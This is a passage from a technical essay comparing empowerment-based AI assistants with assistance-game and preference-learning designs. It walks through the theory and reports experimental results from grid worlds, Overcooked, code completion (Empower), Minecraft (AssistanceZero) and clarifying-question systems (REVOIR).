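Suppose the assistant puts the probability of Lisbon at 0.9, but only 60 percent of such travelers want to go there. Buying is then worth 0.6 on average and keeping the tickets is worth 0.8, so the same bonus gains 0.2. Like insurance, the bonus leaves the traveler slightly worse off when the assistant's estimate is right and better off by a larger amount when it is badly wrong.

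Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on how well empowerment tracks what people want when nobody has modeled their wants. The main theoretical result on this question is the guaranteed minimum on average reward from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. In symbols:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $J$ is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The theorem uses natural units of information, each equal to about 1.44 bits. With one unit of effective empowerment, the average reward must be at least 0.54 if $\beta = 5$, but only at least 0.27 if $\beta = 10$.

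The proof has three steps:

1. Over a very long horizon, a single action hardly affects where the person ends up. What matters is what they are trying to achieve. Their actions therefore carry no more information about the distant future than about their reward.
2. A person's actions reveal their reward only if some actions serve it better than others. Someone with nothing to gain from any choice would act at random and reveal nothing.
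3. If the actions carry a lot of information, the person must be earning noticeably more than they would by acting at random. This sets the minimum on their reward.

The first step is awkward for anyone who wants to avoid inferring goals. High effective empowerment guarantees that people's actions reveal a lot about what they want, which also makes their goals easier to infer.

The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. It relies on the same simple model of human error as goal inference, so Du and colleagues' criticism of that model also applies. Every state must be reachable, and the proof treats the distant future as independent of where the person is now, which fails if, for example, they have bought a non-refundable ticket. The horizon must be "sufficiently" long, but the theorem doesn't specify how long. The grid-world experiments used a discount of 0.9, which gives an effective horizon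 of about ten steps.

Myers and colleagues note that if rewards are not spread evenly, empowerment would need a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. A designer who could calculate that correction would already have probabilities for people's goals, and adding the correction to empowerment would produce a hybrid.

### The grid-world and Overcooked experiments

To train an assistant on effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues used two predictors of future states. One is given the person's current action and the other isn't. The assistant's reward increases the more the first predictor outperforms the second. For example, if the first gave a later state a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.125, the reward would be $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

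The first tests used harder versions of Du and colleagues' block-moving grid world, with up to ten blocks instead of two. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' variance proxy but ended up performing about as well. With more blocks, the proxy did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two other assistants, one that inferred the person's goal and one that inferred their reward function, also failed on all but the easiest version.

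The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. A model trained to imitate human players played the person's role. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

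Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens, 21 to 40 percent above the random assistant. But the assistant that inferred rewards was no better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this baseline as recovering a reward from a learned estimate of how good each action was. The result shows that one method of preference learning failed in this game, which is weak evidence about preference learning as a whole. The comparison also did not include an assistant that knew the game's obvious goal, delivering soup.

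One episode shows how the two aims can differ. The assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It was following the person's lead, which its objective rewards. An assistant whose objective was to make soup as soon as possible might have finished filling the second pot instead.

### Empowerment for language models

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programs that suggest code while someone types. Their method, Empower, starts from the observation that people have little influence while they write boilerplate, because anyone could predict it. The assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the person has a real decision to make. Training works as follows:

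1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each possible continuation in the original text, from one token (a word or part of a word) up to the end.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation and then stop.

In symbols, the length of the continuation is:

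$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\}$$

With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability of at least 0.8. If the model gives the next five tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five, so the assistant learns to write only the first four.

The predictability of text is only loosely linked to empowerment. Predictable text must have low empowerment, because a choice can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the choice. But text can be hard to predict and still have low empowerment. A programmer's choice of variable name, for example, is hard to guess and usually changes nothing, yet Empower still stops there.

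Empower also makes assumptions about goals. The language model's prediction is in effect an average over the goals a programmer might have, weighted by how common each one is, so a continuation with a probability of 80 percent has to suit most of that range. A lay summary of the 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training data as text the assistant "is confident every human would write." The assistants' instructions also included "try to infer what the human wants". Empower is therefore close to an assistant that infers goals and acts only when the same action suits nearly all the likely ones.

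### What the coding experiments compared

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with large language models playing the programmer. They compared it with untrained models, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and with models trained to continue for a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | With the best alternative |
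|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower ranked first in every comparison, though its lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192 percent over an assistant trained on fixed-length continuations. That is about the relative difference between 9.7 and 28.2 percent in the fourth row's setting, where the best alternative was an untrained model at 17.0 percent. The same model wrote the training programs and later played the programmer, which may have made its text unusually easy to predict.

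18 people tried two assistants without knowing which was which. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Both were versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

| Result | Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
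|---|---|---|
| Preferred for real use | 78% | 22% |
| Judged more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not. The acceptance rate was 31 percent higher with Empower. But Empower made fewer suggestions, so people accepted only about 17 each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant.

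Acceptance is also a poor measure of help. In the simulations with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the programmer accepted 54 percent of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant capped at ten tokens and 32 percent from Empower, but solved far fewer problems with the untrained assistant. The human study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. With $\eta = 4$, a continuation needed a probability of only about 6 percent.

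The Empower result is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time. It doesn't test preference learning, because the assistant Empower was compared with wasn't trained on human ratings, kept no explicit estimate of the user's goal and asked no questions. Nobody yet knows whether Empower would beat an assistant with any of these features.

### How far assistance games now scale

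The argument from limited computation used to be strong. An assistance game requires planning under uncertainty about the person's reward, and early versions could handle only a few goals. The method in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) still checked every possible goal one by one, which becomes impractical as the number of goals grows.

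Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correctly placed or removed block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

A standard trial-and-error learning method failed. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after several improvements, the assistant built only 7 percent of the house.

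AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each of 1,100 locations. With ten types, that takes 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each possible house. The network also predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to simulate different moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two simpler assistants, using a simulated person who needed 245 building actions alone.

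| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the person's actions and acts when confident | 2.3% | 240 |
| Same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The first assistant is the most similar one here to Empower because it also does only what it can confidently predict the person would do next. It saved five actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66. An assistant that infers the shape of the roof can build one side while the person works on the other, but one that only predicts the next action can't divide the work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Empower, which benefits from the large amount of boilerplate in code.

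Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When someone broke a block in a wall that was too tall, AssistanceZero removed the other blocks at that height.

This success depended on a good model of the person. Simulated builders that maximized reward finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play and finished 44 percent. The project also had two advantages that a general assistant lacks. Its designers had a dataset of houses to serve as goals, and each participant's goal house stayed the same throughout.

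Language models may supply some of what is missing. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that are expressed in ordinary language and can change during a conversation. It finds that tracking these goals explicitly helps in three test domains. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to decide when an assistant should ask a question. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list a few things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act with that answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

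In the example at the start of this section, an assistant that is 90 percent sure the traveler wants Lisbon expects a payoff of 0.9 from buying now. If it could message the traveler, a reliable answer would raise this to 1, so asking makes sense if the inconvenience to the traveler is less than 0.1.

In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. A variant of REVOIR that chose questions by how many bits they would reveal about the user's intent was nearly as accurate at answering ambiguous questions, but it asked the user more questions. Counting bits has the same weakness here as in empowerment, because the count includes information that makes no difference to what the assistant should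 do.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead and was tested only with simulated users. Extra computing power alone did not produce similar behavior in ordinary reasoning models, which asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let them reason for longer.

### What remains of the argument from limited computation

Better engineering won't remove every limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person sees what they want each round and acts, and the assistant responds to the action. Even with only eight possible wants and eight actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 280 trillion pairs of policies. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Their average reward eventually reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the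 best fixed pair of policies would earn.

They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This gives little support to empowerment, because the limit also applies to efficient assistants with an empowerment bonus. The limit also concerns only the worst case, so an assistant can do better in games with more structure, such as those set in houses.

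The method's running time depends on how many different things the person might want, so it is unusable when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the assistant can't influence what the person will want later, so their guarantee doesn't cover the problem that path-specific objectives address.

Empowerment is also hard to compute. Du and colleagues' proxy failed with five blocks, and Empower uses a rough upper bound. In practice, designers choose between two approximations, depending on what they have to work with. Empower needed about 4,000 programs and one round of training, while AssistanceZero needed a simulator, a set of goals and recordings of people at work. Empowerment is still attractive where these are unavailable, but the claim that assistance games don't scale is no longer a good general reason to prefer it.

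A direct test would be to add an empowerment bonus to an assistance-game solver and vary how many of the true goals are missing from its training data. If the redundancy argument is right, the bonus should never help when the models are correct and might help as they get worse. No published study appears to have done this.

### When options are valuable in themselves

People may like having choices even if they never use them. If having eight tickets is worth 0.3 to a traveler because they enjoy the freedom, a correct reward function already includes that value, and an assistant that learns the reward will protect the tickets. A separate empowerment term helps only if the designer left this value out, which is another case of a wrong model. This omission is realistic, since participants in Javdani and colleagues' robot studies felt less in control with the assistant that planned over all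 their goals.

The objection has less force against someone who rejects average benefit as the standard. In the earlier example, the assistant is correctly 90 percent sure of Lisbon. Among 100 such travelers, buying gives 90 a value of 1 and the other 10 nothing, while keeping the refundable tickets gives all 100 a value of 0.8. Buying has the higher total, 90 against 80, but a designer could reasonably refuse to strand people with unusual goals so that the majority can save some money.

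Others hold that people have a right to certain options regardless of what they currently want, or that nobody should depend on an assistant's goodwill. These are moral claims, so better preference learning can't make them redundant. But they support a floor or a guarantee better than they support a bonus, because a large enough reward can always outweigh a bonus.

### What each design has to know

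Empowerment removes the need to know one person's goal, and designers often present it as a way to need less knowledge. But the hybrid and constrained designs meant to fix its problems add other requirements.

Learning preferences is demanding too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the standard assistance game requires a model of how people act and requires the person and robot to start with the same probabilities for the person's possible goals. If someone does something very unlikely under every goal, the robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals while a person is still acting, notes that inferring a goal late limits how much the model can help, and that an early, wrong inference can be very harmful.

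In the table, "dynamics" means how actions change the world.

| Design | Goals | Dynamics | Model of the person | Anything else | How it fails if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | All plausible goals, with probabilities | Yes | How they act for each goal | – | Pursues the wrong goal with confidence |
| Effective empowerment alone | None, but the designer decides which outcomes differ | Learned from experience | Their observed actions | – | Protects trivial or habitual choices and resists commitment |
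| Empower | None listed | No | What people usually write | A threshold for stopping | Finishes an unusual program in the usual way |
| Task reward plus empowerment | A task reward | Yes | What they are able to do | A weight | Hovers instead of landing, or gives options away |
| Empowerment only under uncertainty | All plausible goals, with probabilities | Yes | How they act for each goal | Reliable confidence estimates | Drops the protection when it is confident but wrong |
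| Empowerment floor | A task reward | Yes | What they are able to do | A minimum level and often a baseline | Blocks a wanted commitment or permits a serious loss |
| Penalty for lost options | Which options count | Yes, including what would happen without the assistant | What they would do without it | A baseline | Interferes with other people's choices or undoes its own work |
| Path-specific objective | Whatever the original objective needs | Yes | How their preferences would develop by default | A causal graph | Influences the person by a route missing from the graph |
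| Requests override empowerment | The request itself | Enough to explain the consequences | Whether they understand and agree freely | Rules for silence and for other people's consent | Carries out a mistaken or pressured request |
| Guaranteed options | Which options are important | Yes, including everything the assistant could do | What they can do without its cooperation | Who controls each permission | Counts an option as secure when someone can remove it |
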